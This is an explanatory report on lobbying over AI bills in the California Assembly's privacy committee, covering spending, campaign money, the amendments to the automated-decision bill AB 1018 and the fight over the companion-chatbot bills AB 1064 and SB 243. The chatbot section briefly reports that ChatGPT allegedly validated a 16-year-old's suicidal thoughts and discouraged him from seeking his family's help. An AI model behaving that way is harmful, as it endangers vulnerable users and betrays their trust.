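# Lobbying over AI bills in the California Assembly's privacy committee

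## The committee, the groups that lobby it and what they spend

The Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is a standing committee of the California State Assembly, the lower house of the state's legislature. It has fifteen members, and its chair is Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from the suburbs east of San Francisco. The committee's home page, *Welcome to Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, lists its subjects as privacy, personal information, data security, information technology, false advertising and consumer protection generally. The list does not mention artificial intelligence, but most AI bills involve at least one of those subjects. Soon after becoming chair, Bauer-Kahan said that any AI bill would likely have to pass through her committee, Bloomberg Law reported in *AI To Be Top Focus for California Privacy Committee, Chair Says* (2024).

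The committee also considers bills from the Senate. Its *Agenda* for June 16, 2026 listed only Senate measures, including a bill on toys with chatbots inside them and another on digital replicas of people.

Many of the largest AI developers have their headquarters in California, and Congress has passed little AI law, so the state's bills draw lobbyists from well beyond Sacramento. CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers state government, counted more than 50 bills regulating AI in the two-year session that opened in December 2024. The count appears in *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026), an analysis that Piedmont Exedra carried.

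### How a bill moves, and where a lobbyist can act

Every bill has an author, the legislator who carries it. Many also have a sponsor, an outside group that proposes the bill or formally backs it. Bills that start in the Assembly have the prefix AB, and those that start in the Senate have the prefix SB.

Most AI bills in the Assembly face their first real test in a policy committee, the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under its *2025-2026 Committee Rules*, a bill's author must submit amendments by noon on the Friday eleven days before a Tuesday hearing. Letters from groups explaining why they support or oppose the bill are due by noon the following Tuesday, a week before the hearing. Groups therefore have about four days to read the amended text and respond. Staff mention letters that arrive on time in their analysis, which is published at least 24 hours before the hearing,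 and may choose to include late ones.

In a hearing transcript that CalMatters published, Bauer-Kahan allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each, and let everyone else register support or opposition. She directed people with more to say to the online portal and said the committee reads all the letters. Lobbyists and sponsors may not present bills, and the chair may not preside over her own bills.

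The voting rule favors opponents. A bill needs a majority of the whole committee, or eight of its fifteen members, however many are present. An absence or abstention therefore has the same effect as a no vote, so a lobbyist can stop a bill without persuading anyone to vote against it.

Lobbyists also bargain over text, since a bill's author may give up a provision to end a powerful group's opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) records such trades in its bill lists. CalChamber (2026) explained in its July list that it had dropped its opposition to SB 1168, an energy bill, after June amendments replaced a surcharge on data centers' electricity with an instruction to regulators to study rates.

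A bill that costs the state money goes next to the Appropriations Committee. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *2025-26 Committee Rules* generally send any bill with a fiscal effect of $150,000 or more in a single year to the suspense file, a list of bills held for a vote before the committee's fiscal deadline. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Rules of Procedure* set a lower threshold of $50,000 for costs to the state's General Fund. A bill can reach either threshold if it requires an agency to hire one or two people to enforce it.

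Here lobbyists oppose a bill by arguing that it would cost the state more than its author admits. The Assembly committee's rules limit its regular hearings to fiscal impact, and nobody testifies when the members vote on the suspense file, so any persuading at that point happens outside the hearing room.

A bill needs votes from 41 of the Assembly's 80 members to pass on the floor. Groups send every member floor alerts, which are short notices urging a yes or no vote, and their lobbyists wait near the chamber to speak to members in person. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, a nonprofit that favors AI regulation, told the Dutch research group SOMO that about a hundred people were lobbying members in the last days of the 2025 session, and that half of them had come to defeat AB 1018, a bill on automated decision systems. SOMO's *The United States* gives no other source for her count, and Gordon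 was on the losing side, so it is best read as her impression of the crowd.

A bill's text can still change late in the session. On September 11, 2025, with the session nearly over, the Privacy committee met at the call of its chair. The only item on its *Agenda* (2025) was SB 53, Senator Scott Wiener's bill on the developers of large AI models.

A bill that passes its first house goes through the same steps in the second, so opponents can try to influence another policy committee, another Appropriations vote and another floor vote. Assembly bills on AI now usually go to the Senate's own privacy committee for policy review. The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *Welcome to the Standing Committee on Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection* lists artificial intelligence among its subjects. Letters to the committee are due seven days before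 a hearing.

Bills that pass the legislature go to the governor, who can sign or veto them. In 2026 the session was due to end on August 31, and the governor had until September 30 to decide on the bills it sent him. During this month, groups that lost in the legislature write to ask for a veto, and groups that won write to ask for a signature. For *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) obtained such letters from the fall of 2025. One industry coalition asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto both of that year's bills on companion chatbots, AB 1064 and SB 243, while dozens of advocacy groups urged him to sign AB 1064.

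### The industry side

CalChamber, the broadest of the business groups, represents employers of all kinds, including technology companies. SOMO describes it as the coordinator of opposition to AB 1018 among technology companies, insurers, advertisers and financial firms. CalChamber labels some bills it expects to raise costs "cost drivers" and campaigns against them. Each fall it publishes a record of how legislators voted on the bills it cares about. It scheduled the 2026 edition for October 23, eleven days before the election.

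TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) are trade associations, which lobby for the companies that fund them. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to TechNet. Google, Apple and Amazon help to fund the Chamber of Progress, which has no connection to CalChamber despite the name. CCIA's members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and it describes its work on the 2025 session as a mix of lobbying, regulatory engagement and public commentary. When a committee analysis lists a bill's opponents, three of the names may therefore be associations backed by Google, Apple and Amazon, which can also send their own lobbyists.

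The American Innovators Network, a newer group led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator, represents a different part of the industry. In its advertisements, it asks legislators to stand with "Little Tech", the startups that it says cannot absorb the legal costs a large company can.

### The groups that want regulation

Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group founded by James Steyer, is the most prominent group working on chatbots. It sponsored AB 1064, according to its statement on the veto, *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Tech Oversight California is the state arm of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes large technology companies and takes money from philanthropies including the Omidyar Network. Omidyar also funds Tech Policy Press, which published Lima-Strong's article and disclosed the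 connection in it.

The unions treat AI as a workplace issue. The California Labor Federation is the state's umbrella body for unions in the AFL-CIO, and SEIU California represents the state's locals of the Service Employees International Union, many of whose members work in health care and public services. Both get their money mainly from members' dues and lobby on many issues besides technology. TechEquity works with them on issues involving software that screens workers and tenants.

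The AI safety groups focus on the most powerful models and the risk of catastrophic harm. They became known in Sacramento through SB 1047, Wiener's AI safety bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode and the economic policy group Economic Security California Action cosponsored it.

### What the filings add up to

Lima-Strong reviewed the state lobbying disclosures of six of these groups for the first half of 2025. All six were active on AB 1064, the bill that would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots.

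| Group | Reported lobbying, January to June 2025 | Position on AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|
| TechNet | nearly $200,000 | oppose |
| Chamber of Progress | nearly $200,000 | oppose |
| CCIA | $60,000 | oppose |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 | oppose |
| Common Sense Media | over $94,000 | support |
| Tech Oversight California | $1,500 | support |

The four industry groups spent a little under $500,000 on lobbying in those six months, and the two advocacy groups spent about $95,500, a ratio of roughly five to one. These totals are a poor measure of what each side spent on any one bill, because they cover everything the groups lobbied on and the trade associations follow dozens of bills. They also leave out CalChamber and the unions, which would add to both sides, and the lobbyists whom the companies employ directly.

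That last omission is the largest that later filings can fill. Meta spent at least $4.6 million on lobbying California officials in 2025, according to the CalMatters analysis in Piedmont Exedra, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying there in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million. If the four industry groups had spent at their first-half pace all year, their combined total would have been about $1 million, less than a quarter of Meta's.

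Companies known mainly for AI spent much less. OpenAI reported more than $155,000 for the year. Anthropic reported more than $200,000, about the same as TechEquity, which spent nearly $200,000 on state advocacy. Andreessen Horowitz spent $300,000, a record for the firm, though CalMatters groups it with cryptocurrency companies, in which it also invests.

Google spent $10 million in 2024 to defeat AI regulations and a bill to fund journalism, almost three times its total for 2025. Its spending more likely fell because the fight over the journalism bill had ended than because it was less worried about AI.

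Meta's and Google's lobbying spending both jumped in the second half of 2025, and both companies listed AB 1064 among their bills, according to the Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026). The final votes on the bill and the governor's decision came in those months. Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, said that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The newspaper found her figure hard to verify, and quarterly reports don't show spending by week. In the same remark, she said the bill never reached the governor's desk, but it did, and he vetoed it.

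### The $2.5 million estimate

The Associated Press reported a larger figure in its coverage of the veto, in a story carried by Newsday (2025). It said the industry's companies and their coalitions had spent at least $2.5 million lobbying against "the measures" in the first six months of the session. The AP attributed the figure to Tech Oversight California, itself a party to the dispute.

The story names none of the companies. It is also unclear about which bills they were lobbying on, because the sentence before mentions both the two chatbot bills and a "slew" of AI bills. It would be a mistake to read the $2.5 million as the amount spent to defeat AB 1064. *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* (Wu, 2025) gave the same figure for tech companies' spending on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, without tying it to particular bills. This broader reading fits the filings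 better. Meta and Google alone reported over $8 million for the full year, with more of it in the second half, so $2.5 million is about what one would expect the industry to spend on all its lobbying in the first half.

### Advertising

Ads are easier to tie to a bill because they often name it. Lima-Strong found, using Meta's public library of political ads, that the American Innovators Network spent over $50,000 on more than 90 ads about California politics in about three months up to late September 2025. More than two dozen attacked AB 1064, and dozens more attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills. TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on over a dozen ads against AB 1064.

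These sums are small for political advertising, but the American Innovators Network paid more for three months of ads than it had reported for six months of lobbying. Lobbying filings alone would therefore miss more than half of its combined spending on the two. The ad library covers only Meta's own platforms, but CalChamber's campaign during the debate over AB 1018, which asked officials to "Keep California leading the AI race", also ran on YouTube.

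### Campaign money

The largest sums by far go into elections. AI and cryptocurrency companies spent $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters, and nearly $30 million of that came from Meta. That July, Meta put $20 million into a new committee to support state candidates who favor fewer AI regulations. Meta and Google also gave $5 million each to another committee, California Leads, whose only other funder was the venture firm SV Angel.

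Committees like these make independent expenditures, which means they buy ads and mail for or against a candidate without coordinating with any campaign. An individual can give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election, but independent spending has no limit. Johnson and Kimelman found in *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (2026) that such spending in the 2026 legislative races had passed $128 million by October 29, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. They also found that at least 20% of the money contributed to these outside groups came from tech interests.

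California Leads spent $17 million on the 2026 races. Grow California, a committee funded mainly by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. Together they made 30% of all independent expenditures on legislative seats, according to *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires' spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026). Both backed moderate Democrats against more left-leaning ones, and at least nine business-backed Democrats won.

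In Assembly District 67, interest groups spent $9.2 million before the June primary attacking the labor leader Ada Briceño and promoting her rival Mark Pulido, whose own campaign spent $600,000. Briceño blames the spending for her defeat. Most of the money came from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen, whose interests include housing rules and cryptocurrency as well as AI, so it is hard to attribute the spending to AI alone.

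AI investors have also built national political committees. The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge* lists Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's Greg Brockman among the backers of one called Leading the Future, which started with at least $100 million. That money is for races across the country, so it does not belong in a California total.

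Such funds may influence legislators even if no one spends them. Catherine Bracy, TechEquity's founder, argues that legislators see the money and worry that it will be used against them in a future election. The campaign consultant Jim Ross told CalMatters that $39 million is "not a huge amount of money" in statewide politics. Both can be right, since a sum that would make little difference in a race for governor can have a large effect on an Assembly primary.

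Companies can also please an elected official by making behested payments, which are donations to a nonprofit at the official's request. Meta made 34 of these in 2025, totaling $1,245,000, at the request of Newsom and legislators of both parties, among others. Google made one, for $10,000, at the request of Wiener while he was carrying SB 53. Newsom's spokesman said such gifts do not influence the governor or any state decision.

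### What spending records can and cannot show

California requires lobbying groups to report what they spend each quarter, but not how much they spend on each bill, as Ortiz and Johnson explain in *The data center backlash is here* (2026). Google's report for the third quarter of 2024 listed more than 30 bills, the governor's office and several agencies without breaking down the spending, according to LAist. Reports like this show whether a company worked on a bill in a given quarter and whether its total spending was rising.

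Comparing spending from year to year is also getting harder. By August 2026, Amazon and Anthropic were among the companies spending on a group of data center bills, though the utility Pacific Gas & Electric spent more. A company's quarterly total doesn't separate money spent on electricity rates from money spent on chatbots or model safety.

Spending totals also don't show whether a group supported or opposed a bill. Several trade associations lobbied against SB 243 early in 2025 but backed it by September, after its author had narrowed it. A total would not separate what they spent on the bill before the switch from what they spent after it.

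Campaign records are more exact and give the date of each contribution. On September 13, 2024, two weeks after the legislature adjourned, Google gave $107,500 to 39 sitting legislators and the lieutenant governor. The recipients included Buffy Wicks, who sits on the Privacy committee. The timing is consistent with a reward, but also with Google waiting for the session to end before writing its checks. Finding out what a company or association wanted from a bill requires comparing its position letters with the bill's successive drafts.

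## The automated decisions bill: what opponents asked for and what changed

AB 1018's opponents listed their demands in repeated letters, and Bauer-Kahan amended the bill seven times between April 2025 and August 2026, so the demands can be compared with the changes. The bill would have regulated automated decision systems, which produce scores, classifications or recommendations about people to assist or replace human judgment. Employers use them to rank applicants, landlords to screen tenants and lenders to estimate who will default.

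AB 1018 was Bauer-Kahan's third attempt to regulate automated decisions. AB 331 died in the Assembly Appropriations Committee in 2023. AB 2930 died on the Senate floor in 2024 without a vote, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, also titled *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), said the new bill broadly resembled the other two. The main addition was audits by independent third parties, which the analysis called a "substantial but controversial provision".

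### What the 2025 version required

The bill put separate duties on developers, which build a system, and deployers, which use it to make decisions about people. Deployers could be employers, landlords, lenders, hospitals or public agencies.

A developer had to evaluate each system for accuracy and bias before releasing it and at least once a year afterward. For bias, the developer had to record whether the system would intentionally treat people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex (disparate treatment), and whether it was likely to affect such groups differently whatever the intent (disparate impact). An outside auditor would check the developer's work, and deployers would receive the results.

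The April 2025 text required deployers to give notice and hear appeals. Suppose a landlord's software lowers an applicant's score because someone else with the same name was evicted. The landlord had to tell the applicant beforehand that software would be used in the decision, and offer a reasonable chance to opt out. Within five days of rejecting the applicant, the landlord had to send a second notice listing the personal information the software had used and where it came from. The applicant could then correct the record or appeal. If that changed the result, the landlord had 30 days to correct the decision.

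Deployers whose systems affected 6,000 or more people in three years also needed an outside auditor to assess the effects, first by 2030 and then every three years. The attorney general, local prosecutors, the state's Civil Rights Department and, for employment, the Labor Commissioner could sue for up to $25,000 per violation. The people affected could not sue under the bill.

SEIU California and TechEquity sponsored the bill. They pointed to lending models that were twice as likely to reject Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances, and to health software that underestimated the care Black patients needed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reported in *Strong Bill Protecting Consumers from Harms of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) that it was one of 48 organizations that signed a joint letter of support.

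The Assembly passed the bill 50 to 16 on June 2, 2025, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 11 to 2 in July, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025).

### Tools that assist a person

CalChamber's coalition wrote to three committees in April, June and August 2025. The first letter, the California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), listed "minimal changes" that the coalition repeated with small revisions all year.

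The coalition objected mainly to the bill's scope. It wanted the bill to cover only systems that "fully replace human decision-making", with nobody able to step in and change the result. It argued that the words "assist" and "facilitate" could make the bill cover a calendar program that shows whether a business can fit in a customer, a phone system that routes callers at a medical center, or a simple job search.

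Senate Judiciary staff noted that the phrase "assist or replace" was already in California law, and that the year's other bills on the subject used the same definition. The law they cited only requires the state to keep an inventory of its own systems, so the wording had never carried penalties. But that law's definition of a "high-risk" system includes systems that assist a human with a decision of legal or similar significance. The coalition claimed that a tool is high-risk only if it replaces the human, which is a narrower definition than the state's existing one.

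The coalition's limit could leave out tools like the staff's leading example of bias, an experimental Amazon hiring tool that gave applicants one to five stars and turned out to favor men. If the law covered only tools that replace human decisions, a company could keep such a tool outside it by having a recruiter look at the stars before choosing.

The calendar and phone examples were fairer criticisms of the bill's early text than of later versions. Bauer-Kahan eventually limited the bill to systems that "profile" a person, which excluded ordinary appointment calendars. A system profiles a person if it takes in personal information and produces an output that evaluates the person or predicts something about them.

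### Notices, appeals and audits

The coalition also wanted the notices and the rights to correct and appeal deleted entirely. It argued that they were expensive and had nothing to do with reducing bias. Its most detailed example was a staffing agency, whose search of its own files or a job board can return thousands of résumés, many from people who never applied for the job. The coalition said the agency would have to notify all of them and then explain to each one why it had picked someone else.

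Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a UC Berkeley researcher who has audited algorithms for discrimination, argued for notice in LAist's *Why California backed off again from ambitious AI regulation*. She said people cannot contest a decision if they don't know that a system made it. Her point also answers the claim that notice is irrelevant to a bill about bias, because testing shows how a system performs across groups but doesn't reveal that a particular tenant was rejected over someone else's eviction.

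The staffing example was still a good one, and the 2026 text exempted sorting résumés by genuine job qualifications from the requirement to give notice after a decision.

The coalition argued that very few companies, perhaps only one, could carry out the audits. It said a legal requirement would let these auditors overcharge and see trade secrets without having to meet any standard of care. Senate Judiciary staff replied that audits discourage companies from skimping on safety and give assurance that state agencies lack the money and expertise to provide. A shortage of auditors is a better argument for delaying the requirement than for dropping it, and Bauer-Kahan did postpone the developers' audits to 2030. The coalition answered that delaying the audits "kicks them down the road".

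The two sides also disagreed about whether the state needed new discrimination rules. The coalition said that discrimination by software was already illegal and offered to sponsor a bill confirming this. Raji replied that companies and their customers often act as though discrimination law does not apply when software makes the decision. The coalition also objected that AB 1018's one-sentence definitions of disparate impact and disparate treatment departed from decades of case law. In May 2025 Bauer-Kahan limited those definitions to compliance work under the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce called the change helpful in its June letter, but said that an assessment could still label a tool discriminatory when a court would not.

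### Enforcement, small businesses and local rules

The coalition welcomed the absence of a private right of action but wanted the attorney general to be the only enforcer, so that businesses would face one interpretation of the law. It asked for a right to cure, which would give businesses at least 60 days to fix a violation before any penalty. It compared the $25,000 maximum with the fines under California's main privacy law, which it put at $2,500, or $7,500 for an intentional violation.

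These requests would have made AB 1018 even harder to enforce. Raji doubted that state agencies had the resources to enforce it, even with several of them involved. Senate Judiciary staff had cited the same shortage as a reason for the audits, so removing both the audits and the other enforcers would have left the attorney general's office to find violations largely from complaints.

The coalition wanted to exempt any business with 100 employees or fewer. The bill's audit rule instead measured size by the number of people a system affected. That approach has a clear advantage for software, since a firm with twenty employees can screen tens of thousands of applicants. The coalition was concerned that such a firm has no compliance department.

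The coalition also asked for preemption, a clause barring cities and counties from passing their own rules on automated decisions. California has 58 counties and 482 municipalities, and the coalition warned that businesses might have to repeat their assessments for each one. It said that an earlier version of AB 331 had contained a preemption clause and that Bauer-Kahan's prior bills had included a right to cure. Neither bill passed, even with those concessions.

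### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado's governor signed the first comprehensive state law on automated decision systems in May 2024. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. EPIC, writing in support of AB 1018 in June 2025, described the two measures as similar.

Colorado later replaced its law with SB 26-189, and AB 1018's opponents cited this against the bill in August 2026. CCIA's *Floor Alert*, which bears CalChamber's cost driver label, calls Colorado's experience "a warning, not a roadmap". The opponents described the new law as a substantial retreat that was still untested and whose important details still depended on rulemaking, and they said AB 1018 took the same approach.

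In the same alert, they criticized AB 1018 for lacking Colorado's enforcement model, in which only the attorney general can enforce the law and companies get a chance to fix violations first. They could consistently want Colorado's enforcement terms without its duties, but the comparison with Colorado was weaker than it would have been a year earlier, because Bauer-Kahan had just removed the assessments and audits from her bill. Colorado's difficulties are evidence that a broad law was hard to put into practice, but they are weaker evidence about a narrow one.

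### The 2025 amendments and the pause

Bauer-Kahan made the first large concessions in July 2025. She dropped the right to opt out and the audits for deployers, postponed the audits for developers, and cut the number of local prosecutors who could sue. She also agreed to replace the personal notice before a decision with a general one.

The California Chamber of Commerce acknowledged most of this in its August letter, which 23 organizations signed, but remained opposed. It complained that the text did not fully include the promised change to the notice. The amended bill allowed an automatic reply but still required its contents to be specific to the person.

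CalMatters (2025) reported that the bill had more than 70 opponents by September. Many were not technology companies. The opponents listed in the Senate Judiciary analysis include hospitals, insurers, dentists, builders, ten local chambers of commerce and the University of California.

The Judicial Council of California, which makes policy for the state's courts, also objected to the bill. In its *Senate Floor Alert* (2025), it asked senators to vote no unless Bauer-Kahan exempted the judicial branch. It said judges might lose the software they use to assess defendants before trial and to classify sex offenders, along with an online tool that reduces traffic fines for low-income drivers. It estimated that complying would cost $200 million to $300 million a year.

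Legislative staff warned that the bill could cost other state agencies, local agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars. Yet the Department of Technology had reported in May of that year that no state agency used a high-risk automated system, which CalMatters noted conflicted with past evidence.

On September 12, Bauer-Kahan made AB 1018 a two-year bill, so the Legislature could still take it up in 2026. She said in her office's *1018 Legislative Update* that the pause would allow more work with stakeholders and "productive conversations with the Governor's office".

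### What the August 2026 text gave the opponents

Bauer-Kahan brought the bill back on August 21, 2026, ten days before the session ended, with far fewer requirements. She removed the audits and impact assessments and cut the areas of life it covered from sixteen to seven, dropping criminal justice, elections, utilities and legal services, among others. Several of the remaining duties now applied only after an "adverse outcome", such as a rejection, a dismissal or a much worse price.

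The Orange County Business Council called these changes "meaningful improvements" in *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) but stayed opposed because businesses would still face new duties and the risk of lawsuits. The floor alert has no exact date, but its complaints about enforcement fit the August 21 text. On August 28, Bauer-Kahan amended the bill again and conceded two of these complaints.

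The table compares the coalition's main demands with that last version, as it appears on CalMatters' *AB 1018* page, which collects the bill's successive texts.

| Industry demand | Text of August 28, 2026 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only systems that replace a human | Still covers systems that assist one, if they profile a person | No, but narrower |
| Delete the right to opt out | No such right | Yes |
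| Delete third-party audits | No audits | Yes |
| Delete the notices | General website notice allowed before a decision; later notice only for adverse outcomes | No, but lighter |
| Delete the rights to correct and appeal | Both remain for adverse outcomes | No, but narrower |
| Make the attorney general the only enforcer | Attorney general only | Yes |
| Give 60 days to cure a violation | 60 days, until 2030, with exceptions such as knowing violations | Mostly |
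| Exempt businesses with 100 employees or fewer | Deployers with 25 or fewer need not offer correction or appeal | Partly |
| Preempt local rules | No preemption | No |
| Reduce the penalties | Up to $25,000 per violation | No |
| Strike the new discrimination definitions | Definitions remain, with limits on their legal effect | No |
| Keep records for one year, not ten | Five years after use ends | Partly |

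The coalition got much of what it asked for on enforcement and audits, but not the two changes ranked highest in the floor alert, on scope and notices. That helps explain why it still opposed the bill after so many concessions.

One of the largest changes, the removal of the required assessments, is missing from the table because the coalition had not demanded it. In 2025 the coalition asked for companies to assess their own systems in place of outside audits, and said that many already did so. It had complained about the timing and frequency of the assessments, but it argued against the notices on the grounds that a bill requiring assessments didn't need them. The 2026 text kept the notices but no longer required anyone to test for bias, even though the bill had begun with such testing.

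Under the last version, the rejected tenant would have received a general notice on the landlord's website and no chance to opt out. After the rejection, the landlord would have had 30 days to explain the software's role and how to request the details. The tenant could have corrected the mistaken eviction record and appealed, but only if the landlord had more than 25 employees.

### How the bill ended

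The August 28 amendments sent the bill back a step in the Senate. It returned on August 30 to third reading, the stage at which senators can take a final vote, according to GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 1018*. The session ended the next day. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* lists the bill as dead because it failed to pass the Senate by the deadline.

The legislature did pass a narrower bill, SB 947, which restricts how employers use these systems to discipline and fire workers (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

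### How far the amendments show influence

The best evidence that the coalition changed the bill comes from July 2025, when Senate Judiciary staff quoted its objections on opt-outs, audits and enforcement. After each objection, staff wrote that the bill's author had agreed to amendments "in response to these concerns".

The evidence that lobbying led to the August 2026 changes is mostly their timing. The coalition had been asking for the attorney general's sole authority and the 60-day cure period since 2025, and both appeared within about a week of the floor alert. Industry pressure is therefore a likely cause, though Bauer-Kahan may also have been trying to satisfy the governor or undecided senators.

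Other changes more closely match the objections of other opponents. Removing criminal justice from the bill addressed most of the Judicial Council's complaint about pretrial and sentencing software. The coalition had made no specific demand on that subject. Concern about public budgets may also have contributed to the removal of the impact assessments, since an agency that built its own system counted as a developer and would have had to pay for them. Comparing the changes only with CalChamber's letters would make the coalition appear responsible for both.

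The governor's role is harder to trace. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns had helped stop the bill that September. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told CalMatters that she thought the bill could have passed, and that the pause was meant to allow work with the governor. Both accounts could be true. The coalition had sent a copy of its August letter to the governor's legislative staff, so any doubts in his office may have come from the industry's arguments, though they may also have been his own.

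AB 1018's failure in 2026 is less well documented than its amendments. The bill died without a Senate floor vote, as AB 2930 had two years earlier, so the record does not show whether it was short of votes, ran out of time or lost the support of someone who could have brought it to the floor.

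## Chatbots and children: from a vetoed bill to a signed law

In September 2025 the Legislature passed two bills on companion chatbots, AI systems that simulate a social or emotional relationship with their users. Companies such as Replika and Character.AI sell chatbots for that purpose, but teenagers also confide in general assistants like ChatGPT. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. According to *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, ChatGPT allegedly validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from asking his family for help. His parents sued OpenAI. Bauer-Kahan told Lima-Strong that the outcry over such cases had helped her bill, AB 1064, pass with votes from both parties.

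### A safety test and a set of procedures

AB 1064 began as a much wider bill. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* says the first version would also have banned social scoring systems and some facial recognition for children, and required developers to classify their products by risk. In the final version, a company could offer a companion chatbot to a minor only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm or violence and engaging in sexually explicit exchanges.

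AB 1064's test depended on what a chatbot might do, regardless of how hard the company had tried to prevent it. For example, a developer could not have offered a 15-year-old a chatbot that almost always refused to encourage self-harm if the developer knew that the refusals sometimes failed in very long conversations.

SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, a Democrat from Chula Vista, let developers offer chatbots if they followed certain procedures. A developer had to tell users that they were talking to an AI if a reasonable person might be misled. It also had to publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, and refer users who expressed suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If it knew that a user was a minor, it had to remind the user every three hours to take a break and take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit material. Some children's advocates objected that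 a company that never learned a user's age would owe that user none of the extra protections.

### The arguments over AB 1064

The industry's most detailed argument against the bill is a September 19 letter to Newsom, CCIA's *AB 1064 (Bauer-Kahan) Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Veto Request* (2025). The signers, including CCIA, CalChamber and TechNet, argued mainly that the definition of a companion chatbot might cover nearly every chatbot. To meet the definition, a system had to simulate a sustained humanlike relationship, remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted "emotion-based" questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters.

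Most general chatbots can remember a conversation and discuss personal matters, as the letter pointed out. But a system had to meet every part of the definition, so the bill's reach depended heavily on the part about unprompted questions. The letter argued, less convincingly, that a chatbot asking whether a user needs anything is asking about a desire, and that a desire can be an emotion. A better example was a chatbot that prompts a child to write in a journal about their mental state, a practice mental health professionals often recommend.

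Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, made the same argument about educational tools in an op-ed that circulated in the Capitol. The American Innovators Network told voters in ads that the bill would "hurt classrooms".

The industry groups also called the bill's standards subjective. One provision restricted chatbots from prioritizing validation of a user's beliefs over accuracy. Aodhan Downey of CCIA said it could lead to many lawsuits, and other critics said it would make companies and regulators decide what is true. The veto letter objected to the bill's private right of action, which would have let harmed people sue. It also cited the Supreme Court's 2011 decision against California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. That precedent may not settle the question for chatbots, since a Florida judge had rejected Character.AI's free speech defense in a wrongful death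 case.

The letter's worst-case estimate, a loss of $2.7 billion to $40 billion a year in state tax revenue, deserves little weight. It was based on the assumption that California would miss most of AI's economic benefits, even though the bill would have left adults free to use chatbots.

Bauer-Kahan replied that the bill targeted the most harmful features, such as erotica and addictive engagement, and would still have allowed educational tools. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the bill a needed first step so that children "are not treated as test subjects". Common Sense Media argued that companies should meet basic safety requirements before offering chatbots to minors.

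The underlying disagreement was over whether any company could build a useful chatbot that passed AB 1064's test. If none could, the bill was a ban rather than a safety standard. The Privacy committee's staff later wrote that the outputs of such systems are not always predictable, which supports the industry's fear of a ban but also the argument that children should not have been using the products yet.

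### How the groups changed sides on SB 243

Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight California originally supported both bills, while the main technology associations opposed both. Padilla then amended SB 243 to remove third-party audits, exempt video games and smart speakers, and delay some requirements.

CCIA and the Chamber of Progress came to favor SB 243 as an alternative to AB 1064. Kovacevich called SB 243 "practical, targeted, and workable". Days before the final vote, Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support for the bill. The pediatricians warned that it could become "an empty gesture" and that parents could wrongly believe it protected their children. Mothers Against Media Addiction also dropped its support.

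TechNet and the American Innovators Network kept objecting to both bills. The network told Newsom that SB 243 "opens the door to speculative lawsuits" that small companies could not afford. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress preferred SB 243, mainly because companies could comply with it without taking their chatbots away from minors. Fear of litigation alone cannot explain their preference, since SB 243 let injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

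There is unusually direct evidence that lobbying changed SB 243. In 2026 TechNet wrote to the Privacy committee that the audits had been removed from the bill "following industry engagement". Padilla also consulted the governor's office on his late amendments, two people told Lima-Strong, and he said he had worked with the office "very collaboratively".

### What the veto message shows

On October 13, 2025, Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. He wrote that AB 1064 was so broad that it might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. Three weeks earlier, CCIA and its allies had told him that the bill's definition might "sweep in effectively all chatbots". Lima-Strong (2025) noted in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* how closely the veto message echoed the industry's criticisms.

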